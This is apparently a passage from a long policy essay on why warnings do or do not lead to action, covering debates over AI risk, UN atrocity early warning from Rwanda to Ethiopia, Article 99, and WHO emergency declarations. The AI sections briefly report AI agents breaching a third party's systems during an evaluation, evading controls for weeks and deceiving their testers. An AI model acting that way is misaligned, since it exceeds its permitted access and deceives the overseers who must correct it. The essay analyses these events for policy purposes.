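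### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest general version of this outlook in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think its effects may be very large but expect them to take decades, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. In a later guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

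They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. In their view, firms and regulators will not let a system control anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work. They have little trust in efforts to make the model itself safe and more in defences around it, such as restricted access, monitoring and fail-safes. They also warn that limiting who may build advanced models would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

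The breach supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about defences, since OpenAI's were poor, but it fits the rest of their argument less well. The agents reached real systems during an evaluation, before anyone had trusted them with important work. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, which was breached even though it had never adopted OpenAI's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Hugging Face recovered and that one breach is far from a catastrophe.

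### The dispute over frightening language

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that the incident had taught his company how "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" can frighten the public, according to dpa-AFX (2026). He thinks that fear leads to bad decisions and that the biggest risk is asymmetry, meaning that only a few companies or countries have powerful AI.

Some of the Panel's members have similar worries. On the day the brief came out, a reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who had said that people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade ended. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that scientists should establish what they know and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on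 risks*. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much, when the truth is "far more nuanced".

None of these critics showed that Coxon was wrong about what developers believe, or that the developers are wrong. They object to the effect of such language, but they offered no evidence that frightened governments make worse decisions than calm ones. Yoshua Bengio gave a better reason for restraint: other people can shout just as loudly. The loudness of a warning is therefore no evidence that it is right. He wanted scientists to separate what they know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree.

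This also addresses part of the criticism that Tucker and colleagues published two weeks later, because it treats severe loss of control as extrapolation. But the Panel did not quite follow its own advice. The most alarming sentence in its press release was about safeguards "unravelling", and Common Dreams took its headline from that sentence.

### When an interest should change a warning's weight

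Company executives who warn about AI also sell it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". dpa-AFX reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said some predictions by people who build AI sounded like bad science fiction, but also that AI could come to make decisions people no longer understand. Tucker and colleagues suspect hype. A company that admits it cannot safely test its latest model is also advertising the model's power.

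To weigh such a warning, it helps to ask how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose again, using invented figures, that 1% of systems are dangerous and that three people with different interests judge them.

| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the system is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is harmless | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
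| Someone with nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Someone who gains by warning | 80% | 60% | 1.3% |
| Someone who loses by warning | 40% | 1% | 29% |

A warning from someone who gains by giving it hardly changes the probability of danger, because they would have said much the same anyway. Someone who loses by warning misses more than half of the dangers, but is worth listening to when they do speak. Their warning raises the probability from 1% to 29%, which in the earlier example would have been enough for even a state with its own frontier developers to act. Their silence lowers it only from 1% to 0.6%, which is a reason not to be reassured when a company reports no problems with its own product.

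Executives' warnings do not all deserve the same weight. A general warning about humanity's future carries little risk for them and may make the product seem more impressive, though it can also invite regulation. A specific admission, with dates and a named victim, deserves more weight because it exposes the company to lawsuits. Hugging Face's disclosure in July belongs in this second group, since a firm that stores other people's models has good reason to hide a break-in. By September, however, the disclosure had become somewhat good for the company's reputation, and Delangue was reminding the Council that his company had been the first to disclose such an attack. OpenAI's confirmation deserves somewhat less weight than if it had come forward first, because the victim had already gone public.

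Giving up a job to issue a warning, as Coxon did, is good evidence of sincerity, but the warning can still be mistaken.

Those who offer reassurance also have interests, and their claims should be discounted in the same way. Barral works for a company that develops frontier AI. Delangue's company hosts open models, and he told the Council that such models were important tools, while fear of loss of control could lead governments to restrict them. The critics have ties as well. Virginia Dignum, one of the three critics, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, which should if anything make her criticism more credible. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supports the Panel.

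Even a proven interest may not show which way someone is biased. A donor with money in an AI company might like the word "misalignment" because it makes a lapse look like a scientific mystery, or dislike it because a product that its maker cannot reliably control invites much harsher rules than a badly configured network.

A speaker's interests should also count against a claim only when listeners have to take it on trust. Once METR had examined the agents' activity, Altman's motives mattered little in judging whether the attack took place. They still matter in judging his predictions, which nobody can check yet.

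### Measures that do not depend on the diagnosis

Governments can act before settling this dispute because several measures make sense on either reading, though what each measure should cover depends on the reading.

| Measure | If the danger is only negligence | If loss of control is also a real prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Report breaches and damage | Also report concealment or cheating in tests that did no damage |
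| Independent evaluation | Inspect the company's security and test set-up | Also test the model for misaligned goals and for behaving differently under test |
| Liability | Compensates victims and deters carelessness | Still useful, but too late for irreversible harm |
| New training methods | Leave to the developer | May be needed even where security is good |
| Halting training at a capability threshold | Hard to justify | Worth considering if the probability is high enough |

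People on both sides already support the first two measures. Delangue rejects fear-based narratives, but he asked the Council to strengthen standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The two groups disagreed about almost everything that makes the scenario frightening, but they agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting were worthwhile.

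A halt in training has no such common support. In the earlier example it required a probability of harm above 22%, and someone who considers loss of control a distraction will put the probability far lower. The critics also reasonably worry about governments acting on alarm without settled rules. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, and officials reversed it after 18 days. The July article in Tech Policy Press cites this as the kind of discretionary intervention that states may end up using if they dismiss existing law as unfit for frontier AI.

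The most useful compromise is probably to define an incident so that it includes agents deceiving their testers, even when they cause no damage. If governments accept only the negligence reading, they will ask for reports of damage, and this deception will go unreported. Including it would add little work and would produce the evidence both sides lack about whether companies with good security see the same behaviour.

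## Whether warnings fail for lack of knowledge or lack of will: mass atrocities

A wider definition of an AI incident would give governments more reports. Whether they would then act depends on why they failed to act on earlier warnings. A better scientific panel should help if they did not know enough, but it would change little if they knew and preferred to do nothing. In the decision rule, a government that lacks knowledge has the wrong p. One that lacks will may have p about right, but it thinks C is too high or cares little about L because the loss falls on other people.

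The UN's record on mass atrocities (genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity) is a good test of whether warnings fail for lack of knowledge or lack of will, because investigators have read the cables and minutes and can say what officials knew at the time.

### Warnings that get stuck and warnings that do not persuade

Herbert Wulf and Tobias Debiel compared five regional organisations in Africa, Asia and the Pacific in *Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanisms* (2009) and pointed to poor links between the people who collect information and the people who decide. Even a correct, early warning can fail to reach those who decide. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, in *Warning about War* (2019), treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. Whether a minister who reads it believes it depends largely on who sent it, what it contains and when it arrives.

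If a warning never reaches the minister, a direct line would fix the problem. If the minister doubts the warning, a trusted source or a clearer message could help. None of these works if the minister believes the warning but does not want to pay for a response. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues put most of the blame on this third problem, specifically on poor incentives and a low tolerance for risk. They cite an International Monetary Fund paper which found that each dollar spent on preventing conflict returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had one. Donor governments are nevertheless cutting their aid budgets. They may doubt the figure, but the more important reason is probably that most of the return goes to others.

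### Rwanda in 1994

In January 1994 the UN had a peacekeeping force in Rwanda to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and a mainly Tutsi rebel movement. On 11 January its commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant who trained a militia called the Interahamwe. According to the independent inquiry the UN published in 1999, Dallaire reported that the informant had been ordered to register every Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. The informant claimed his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would pull out, and offered to show the UN a cache of at least 135 weapons.

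Dallaire told headquarters he meant to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance only on protecting the informant, and admitted that the tip might be a trap. The UN's peacekeeping department, then under Kofi Annan, forbade the raid because it thought the force's mandate did not allow it. Its officials wanted above all to avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force". They told Dallaire and the UN's envoy to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and to the Belgian, French and US ambassadors. Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. The head of his party reportedly ordered his people to hand out weapons faster.

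Nobody informed the Security Council, and the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said he did not see the cable until later. The genocide began on the night of 6 April, 85 days after Dallaire sent the cable. Hutu extremists killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days, most of them Tutsi. On the first day they killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its troops, as the informant had said the extremists hoped it would.

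Ignorance may reasonably explain the Council's inaction up to that point, but not what came next. By 8 April the force had told headquarters of a "very well planned, organized" campaign of terror, and television soon showed bodies floating down rivers. On 21 April the Council cut the force to a minimum. It did not authorise a larger one until 17 May, and for weeks afterwards hardly any government offered troops. Some members refused to use the word genocide in the resolution, a reluctance the inquiry attributed to a lack of will to act.

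Ingvar Carlsson, the former Swedish prime minister who led the inquiry, told reporters that the "overriding failure" was a lack of resources and commitment (United Nations, *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team*, 1999). His report also criticises officials for keeping the cable from the Council, and finds that the UN was poor at analysing what it knew. Just Security's *Why the United Nations Keeps Failing Victims of Atrocity Crimes*, an essay by a former UN special adviser, states that a main finding of the inquiry was that information failed to reach those who could act. That fairly describes what happened to the cable, but Carlsson considered the lack of resources and commitment the more important failure.

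### Sri Lanka in 2009

In early 2009 the Sri Lankan army was closing in on the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, and many civilians were trapped in the war zone. UN staff were using a rigorous method to count the dead, but senior officials dismissed the counts as unverified and repeatedly softened statements to remove casualty figures. The top UN official in the country also played down satellite images that confirmed heavy shelling. These findings come from an internal UN review, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *UN slams its own response to Sri Lanka's civil war*.

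The UN blacked out parts of the review before publishing it. TamilNet, a site sympathetic to the Tamil cause, reproduces some of them in *Blacked-out Portions of Charles Petrie's Report* (2015). At a headquarters meeting on 12 March 2009, several of the UN's most senior officials did not stand by the casualty figures, and participants questioned a proposal by the UN human rights office to cite them in a public statement about possible crimes. The war ended about two months later. A UN panel of experts later cited credible estimates of up to 40,000 civilian deaths in the war's final phase. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the review's allegations against the government as unsubstantiated and biased.

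States did no better than the officials, holding no formal meeting on the conflict in the Security Council or the Human Rights Council during its final months. When Charles Petrie delivered the review he had led, then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that the UN system had failed to meet its responsibilities. His statement, published by the UN, named both the UN's own offices and the members of the two councils.

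Petrie's team found that the UN had not kept member states fully informed, and that its actions lacked purpose "in the absence of clear Security Council support", according to the text reposted by Sri Lanka Brief. These findings are probably connected, because an official who expects no Council support has little reason to publish a casualty figure that will anger the government and perhaps cause aid workers to lose access to civilians. Member states then receive less information and can later say that they did not know.

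### How unwillingness produces ignorance

In Rwanda too, the Security Council's known reluctance to act seems to have helped keep it ignorant. McLoughlin, Gifkins and Bellamy (2023), in *The Evolution of Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat*, write that the peacekeeping department kept Dallaire's cable to itself partly because it expected a "Somalia-obsessed" Council to show no interest. Gunmen in Somalia had killed Pakistani and American peacekeepers the year before.

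States have also limited the UN's ability to learn of coming conflicts. In 1988 the Secretary-General's office acquired a unit of 40 people to watch for them. The United States and the Soviet Union disliked having a UN office that collected intelligence, other departments kept recalling the staff they had lent, and Boutros-Ghali closed the unit in 1992. By 2006 a desk officer in the political department had about 18 minutes a day to monitor each country. Ban asked for 96 more posts and got 49.

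States that seem to have failed to act out of ignorance may therefore have been unwilling to find out. This weakens the case for better assessment as a remedy, since the states that would have to fund it and give assessors access may prefer not to know.

Darfur, in western Sudan, shows what can happen when experts disagree. In 2003 government forces and their allies were attacking civilians there. The UN's humanitarian office saw a political crisis that needed an urgent political response, but its political department saw ordinary tribal violence. McLoughlin and colleagues report that the United States and Britain used the political department's description to justify focusing on separate peace talks between northern and southern Sudan. Mukesh Kapila, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in the country, found that governments already had extensive intelligence about destroyed villages, and they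 told him "not to rock the boat".

This was a dispute over interpretation, and governments chose the interpretation that suited them. If the two offices had agreed, the governments would have lost an excuse, but they might still have put the talks first.

### Why the Council acted in Côte d'Ivoire and not in Ethiopia

After Rwanda and Darfur, the UN improved its analysis of atrocity risks. It appointed special advisers on genocide and on the responsibility to protect, a commitment all states made in 2005 to protect their people from atrocities. By 2009 the advisers had a list of eight risk factors for genocide. In 2014 they published a fuller version that also covered other atrocities.

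In late 2010 the president of Côte d'Ivoire, Laurent Gbagbo, lost an election and refused to leave office. Forces on both sides attacked civilians. Ten years later, war broke out in the Tigray region of Ethiopia between the federal government and the region's ruling party.

| | Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | Ethiopia, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Special advisers' public warning | 29 December 2010, a month after the vote | 12 November 2020, nine days after fighting began |
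| UN peacekeepers in the country | Yes | No |
| Position of the government | Had lost an election | Recognised abroad; later expelled seven senior UN officials |
| Regional organisations | West African bloc and African Union pressed for action | No comparable pressure on the Council |
| Specific request to the Council | 2,000 more troops | None comparable |
| What the Council did | Sent the troops, then authorised "all necessary means" to protect civilians | Talked under "any other business"; issued a press statement in April 2021 |

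Of the cases in *Mass Atrocity Early Warning in the UN Secretariat* (McLoughlin and Gifkins, 2023), a short version of the longer study, Ethiopia had the most specific warning and the poorest response. That is hard to explain by ignorance. In Côte d'Ivoire, the Security Council already had a force on the ground, had received only a modest request, and was dealing with a president whom neighbouring countries wanted gone. In Ethiopia, it would have had to start from nothing against the wishes of a recognised government. The will to act may therefore depend a good deal on how easy it is to act.

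The contrast is less clear than the two authors suggest. They write that the response in Côte d'Ivoire "halted atrocities", but about 3,000 people died in the crisis. The Council approved more troops three weeks after the advisers' first statement, but did not authorise all necessary means until 91 days after it. In Rwanda, the genocide began less than 91 days after Dallaire's cable.

The Ethiopian warning was also less prescient than McLoughlin and colleagues claim. By their own account, media and human rights groups in mid-2020 were looking mainly at the killing of a popular singer from another region, and the advisers' statement came after the war started. But the atrocities continued through 2021 and 2022, so the Council had plenty of time to respond to the warning.

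### The veto and Article 99

A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a binding order against itself. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain only when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, and an abstention does not count as a veto. A permanent member could therefore veto an order aimed at an AI developer based in its own country.

The failures in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia happened without any permanent member casting a veto. The Council cut the force in Rwanda by agreement and never met formally on Sri Lanka. Much of the veto's effect comes before any vote, because members seldom spend time on a text they expect to fail, and officials seldom risk their reputations on one. Counting vetoes therefore understates that effect. But abolishing the veto would not have produced troops for Rwanda, because hardly any country was willing to send them.

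The Secretary-General has one power that does not depend on the permanent members. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace. He does not need proof or a panel's agreement, so he can use this power even when a warning is contested. Under the Council's rules, its president must then call a meeting.

Article 99 convened states quickly over the war in Gaza but could not make them agree. António Guterres invoked it on 6 December 2023, for the first time in almost seven years in office. Two days later the Security Council voted on a demand for an immediate humanitarian ceasefire. Thirteen members supported it, Britain abstained and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then passed a similar but non-binding demand by 153 votes to 10, and the war continued.

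In 2022 the Assembly added a small penalty for vetoes by requiring itself to hold a debate within ten working days of each one. The state that cast the veto has to hear the criticism and may choose to answer it, so the penalty is useful against a state that minds criticism.

### How much of this is hindsight

Dallaire's cable looks damning because readers know what followed. In January 1994 he had doubts about the informant. On 2 March he discounted an ethnic motive for recent killings in Kigali, and the UN's envoy had just written that there was no conclusive evidence of such a motive. When Carlsson's team asked whether anyone could have predicted the genocide, they got very different answers. The team did not criticise headquarters for its view of the mandate, and thought the arms cache was too small to have decided the outcome.

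They did blame officials for their later failures to act, above all for not telling the Council. This criticism holds up without hindsight. Telling the Council would have had almost no downside, so by the decision rule even a small chance that the informant was right would have justified it. A raid needed stronger evidence because it carried more risk.

Selection is a more serious problem than hindsight. Suppose monitors issue 100 warnings of atrocities, ten are true, and acting on a true warning always prevents the harm. If states act on two of the ten true warnings, eight atrocities follow; if they act on nine, one follows. In both cases, a researcher who studies only the atrocities will find that states ignored a warning before every one. The researcher therefore cannot tell whether states hardly ever act on true warnings or nearly always do, and also misses the 90 false warnings.

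McLoughlin and colleagues cite earlier work by Alex Bellamy and Edward Luck that seems to support the lack-of-will explanation. Bellamy and Luck found ample warning before the failures and less information before the successes. But a crisis that ends early produces less information, and researchers don't search the archives to investigate a massacre that did not happen. McLoughlin and colleagues do include a partial success, Côte d'Ivoire, which helps, but one such case among four chosen as illustrations cannot show how often good warnings work.

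These objections apply less to the best evidence of unwillingness, which is what states did once the killing was public. But that evidence is also less informative about early warning. By May 1994 the UN needed 5,500 troops in the middle of a genocide, whereas in January Dallaire had proposed to use troops he already had. States that refused to take part in that rescue might still have agreed to a smaller precaution, but the Council's conduct before the genocide makes this doubtful. When it set up the force in October 1993, it dropped a proposal that the peacekeepers help recover weapons, and it was still asking for savings on 5 April, the day before the killing began.

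### What carries over to an AI body

The UN Panel publishes its own findings, so no department can withhold them as one withheld Dallaire's cable. An AI warning is most likely to be held up inside a developer. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were evading controls for weeks before anyone outside the company heard of it. Better assessment would therefore help more if it meant access to what companies know than if it meant better-written briefs.

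The atrocity record gives little reason to expect the Security Council to issue a binding order against the wishes of the United States or China, even if a warning reached it. The record also gives some reason to expect those responsible for warnings to censor themselves before then. According to Just Security, the UN's special advisers on atrocities work under an unwritten rule that they should not raise the alarm when the rest of the UN is against it. The UN Panel's members have no such superiors to please, but seeking a broad consensus may also soften their warnings. If the Panel and the International AI Safety Report gave different accounts of the same danger, governments could choose between them, as they did over Darfur.

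People told Carlsson's team that Rwanda was of no strategic interest to other countries, so the states that could have helped were bystanders. With AI, the United States and China have a motive to act that the Council lacked in 1994, because a loss of control over frontier AI could harm them too. But they would also bear most of the burden of a restriction. So far they have dealt with this by talking to each other outside the UN.

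Guterres could still invoke Article 99 over AI without waiting for the Panel to agree. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so he no longer needs the permanent members to support his reappointment. He would get a meeting within days, but the Council already held one on AI in September, and he didn't have to invoke the article. A meeting would be worth more if members had something modest and specific to approve, as they did when the mission in Côte d'Ivoire asked for 2,000 troops.

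## Whether an official can raise the alarm when advisers disagree: the World Health Organization

Article 99 lets the UN Secretary-General bring a danger to the Security Council, but the Council then decides how to classify it. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can go further and declare an international emergency in WHO's own name, even if most of the expert advisers oppose it. No official at any of the AI bodies has this power. WHO has made nine such declarations since 2009, one against the majority of its advisers and one before they had met.

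### How an outbreak becomes an international emergency

The power comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. Governments adopted the current version in 2005, two years after SARS, a new respiratory disease that China had been slow to report, spread around the world. A report of an outbreak can go through five steps:

1. Notify. A government that learns of a worrying outbreak asks whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to cross borders, and whether it is likely to lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.
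2. Verify. WHO's staff may also use unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages from doctors. They must ask the government concerned about the report, and it has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it refuses to work with WHO and the risk is large enough, WHO may tell other states what it knows.
3. Consult. A Director-General who thinks there is an emergency consults the state where it is happening. If the two agree, the advisers need only say what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the advisers must first give their view on whether it is an emergency.
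4. Advise. The advisers form an Emergency Committee, which the Director-General appoints for each event from a standing list of experts. The affected state may present its case to them.
5. Declare. The Director-General makes the final decision and issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. No state has to follow them.

An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, endangers other states by spreading across borders, and may need a coordinated international response. The affected state has a say at several points but no veto, a large difference from the Security Council.

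The deadlines are less strict in practice. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. They asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January, about a day late. The Regulations contain no penalty for a late answer.

| Emergency | First report or confirmation | Declaration | Days between | Advice of the Emergency Committee |
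|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | In favour |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Unanimously in favour, at its first meeting |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Split about evenly on 22–23 January; nearly all in favour a week later |
| Mpox | 13 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 71 | Against in June; nine to six against in July |
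| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | First met two days after the declaration, and agreed |

### When the advisers agreed: H1N1 and Ebola

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency over H1N1 swine flu on the day the committee first met. WHO had a separate six-phase scale for flu pandemics, and she raised it to phase 6, the highest, on 11 June 2009. The phases measured how widely a virus was spreading, not how ill it made people. Some European governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments ended up with millions of doses they did not need.

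A year later, an investigation in the medical journal BMJ and a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of overreacting. Some of its flu advisers had done paid work for drug companies, and WHO had kept the committee's membership secret. In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, a US physician, found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy and the lack of a consistent measure of severity.

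Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from H1N1, and researchers later estimated that it killed between 152,000 and 575,000 people in the first year, so it was not really a false alarm. The phases tracked the spread correctly, but it was a mistake to use them as the trigger for an expensive purchase, because they measured only spread.

The Ebola declaration of 2014 can more reasonably be called a failure. WHO reported the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March, with 49 cases. Eight days later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, whose staff were treating the patients, called the epidemic unprecedented in its spread, and a WHO spokesman publicly played this down. In June the charity warned that the epidemic was out of control. Chan did not convene the committee until 6 August, and by the time she declared an emergency there were about 1,700 cases.

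Nobody had consulted the advisers, so they had not disagreed. According to internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015, senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June but worried that it could anger the affected countries and harm their economies. A review panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, found the delay unjustifiable. A rule about how to treat divided advice does not help if the only official who can start the procedure chooses not to.

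### When the advisers disagreed: COVID-19 and mpox

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who succeeded Chan in 2017, did consult the emergency committee early about COVID-19. It met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split about evenly. Several members thought it was too soon to declare an emergency, with so few cases outside China, and some found the choice between "emergency" and "no emergency" too crude. Tedros waited until the committee met again a week later. Nearly all its members then favoured declaring an emergency, and he did so that day. Confirmed cases had meanwhile risen from 584 to about 7,800, though part of the rise came from more testing.

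In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which had reviewed the pandemic at the request of WHO's member states, concluded that the Director-General could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020. Its co-chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but half of WHO's emergency committee had held the same view at the time.

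Tedros treated a divided committee differently in 2022, when he declared an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox, although most members opposed it. On 23 June the committee had advised him not to declare one, and he accepted this, according to the *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Over the next month, reported cases rose from 3,040 to more than 16,000, doubling about every 12 days. He reconvened the committee on 21 July, and nine members were against a declaration and six in favour, according to ScienceInsider's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*. He declared the emergency two days later.

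The opponents had reasonable arguments. Most infections were in 12 countries in Europe and North America, and cases in some of them seemed to be levelling off. Almost all the patients were men who had sex with men and had several partners, so health services knew whom to reach, as The Conversation's *Monkeypox* explains. The disease also seemed mild in these countries. In the statement published by WHO (2022), one of Tedros's reasons for acting was that the virus was spreading in new ways "about which we understand too little". He treated uncertainty as a reason to act, which is the weak form of the precautionary principle.

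He also said that he had to act as a tie-breaker, GDN Online reported, which is a generous description of a vote of nine to six. But a majority vote may be the wrong test for a precaution anyway. Suppose all 15 members had put the chance of a serious international epidemic at 40%, and each voted yes only if it seemed more likely than not. They would have voted unanimously against declaring. Yet in the earlier example of the decision rule, 40% was enough to justify even a halt in training. (The definition of an emergency already refers to risk, so members who applied it literally would have avoided this mistake.)

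By 20 October the committee agreed by consensus that mpox was still an emergency, according to PAHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). This gives Tedros some support, but members may find it easier to continue an emergency than to start one. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, after about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. A member who had voted no could fairly call these numbers small for a global alarm, though the vaccines and warnings that followed the alarm may have kept them low.

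Member states had re-elected Tedros to his second and last term two months before he overruled the committee. In January 2020 he was still in his first term, and declaring an emergency was likely to annoy China. Officials who no longer need votes are presumably freer to declare one, but two decisions are far too few to show that his re-election affected his choice.

### What governments did after the declaration

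The Independent Panel called February 2020, the month after Tedros declared COVID-19 an emergency, a lost month. Most countries did not respond forcefully to the declaration, despite mounting evidence that a highly contagious virus was spreading. Many governments chose to wait and see, and a large number took serious action only in March, when they had many cases of their own or hospitals were filling up.

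On 11 March, 41 days after the formal declaration, Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the Regulations, but far more governments acted after he used it. It is hard to tell how much they were responding to the word and how much to the spread of the disease, since there were by then more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

Governments' slow response weakens the criticism that Tedros declared the emergency a week late. If most governments did little in the month after he declared it on 30 January, they would probably have done little in the five weeks after a declaration on 22 January. WHO can declare an emergency and recommend measures quickly, but there may still be a gap between its warning and governments' response. A declaration helps more when a government already wants to act and needs to justify doing so to its parliament or finance ministry.

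An emergency declaration does not guarantee that countries will follow WHO's advice or that money will arrive. When WHO declared an emergency over mpox in Africa in 2024, experts thought the declaration did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly, according to PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*.

WHO advised against travel restrictions in January 2020, but many states imposed them anyway. An official considering a declaration therefore has to expect that governments may take measures WHO opposes, as well as doing too little of what it recommends. Most of the harm from travel bans falls on the affected country, which gives its government a reason to report the next outbreak late.

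### One alarm for every danger

Fear of such effects has influenced the advice. In June 2019 an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo crossed into Uganda. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) records that the members "extensively debated" how a declaration would affect the response and what unintended consequences it might have. They judged the outbreak an emergency for the country and its region, but not one that met all the criteria for an international emergency. They accepted that it was extraordinary and could spread across borders, but did not think formal recommendations would improve the response. Tedros declared an international emergency 33 days later, after a case in the city of Goma.

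The members were asked whether there was an emergency, but their answer also depended partly on whether they thought announcing one would help. This is understandable, because they could only answer yes or no. They had no official way to say that the danger was serious and regional, that donors should give more, and that borders should stay open.

A single alarm fits badly with the decision rule, under which expensive measures need a higher probability of harm than cheap ones. If the same declaration might prompt both more testing and widespread travel bans, a careful official will wait for evidence that justifies the bans, which delays the testing. People also learn little from a single alarm once it has sounded. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, and it was still in force more than eleven years later. For three of those years, polio and COVID-19 had the same official status.

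Both the Stocking panel and the COVID-19 committee therefore suggested an intermediate level of alert, below a full emergency. When governments amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024, they instead added a level above a full emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several states, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid and fair international action by whole governments, not only their health ministries. Negotiators had considered an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency but left it out.

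The new level should help WHO distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary emergency, and the words "high risk" let a Director-General declare it before the worst has happened. It would not have helped in the regional emergency of 2019. It also would not have helped much on 22 January 2020, because the committee was split over the lower level and was unlikely to have agreed on the higher one.

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them within ten months, so a government that did nothing was bound. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, although neither level of alarm lets WHO order a government to do anything. Italy and Israel were among the other states that rejected them. The United States also says it has left WHO. WHO has not confirmed the withdrawal, and diplomats seem content to leave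 the matter vague, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026).

The pandemic agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would tie a default response to the higher alarm, a pandemic emergency. Participating manufacturers would then make about 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. But states cannot sign the agreement until they have settled an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. Rich and poor countries disagreed over the annex, and by the Assembly of May 2026 they seemed ready to extend the talks by another year, CNA reported. In July WHO (2026) announced that the talks had advanced but would continue. In October the UN adopted a political declaration on pandemics, which WHO (2026) welcomed, but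 the declaration does not replace the annex.

### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

The first big test of the amended rules came eight months after they took effect. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or treatment. Two days later Tedros declared an international emergency. He told reporters that he was the first Director-General to do so before convening a committee (WHO, 2026).

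WHO had little evidence when it made the declaration. Its *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed eight confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had two confirmed cases with no apparent link to each other. WHO acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections, but eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the case counts showed. The statement at first included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, but a second test was negative and WHO corrected the text the same day. The declaration stood because it did not depend on that case.

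This shortcut predated the amendments. Since 2005 the Regulations had allowed a Director-General to declare an emergency before consulting the committee if the affected states agreed, but nobody had done so. Tedros consulted both governments and thanked them for being frank about the risk. If either had objected, he would have had to consult the committee first.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, and also agreed that this was not a pandemic emergency. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said its main aim had been "to support the decision" and to decide whether the event met the criteria (Anderson, 2026, *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat*). Her wording suggests a drawback of declaring an emergency before the committee meets. Advisers then have to judge a public decision by the person who appointed them, and may be less willing to object. In this case the facts were strong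 enough that they would probably have agreed anyway.

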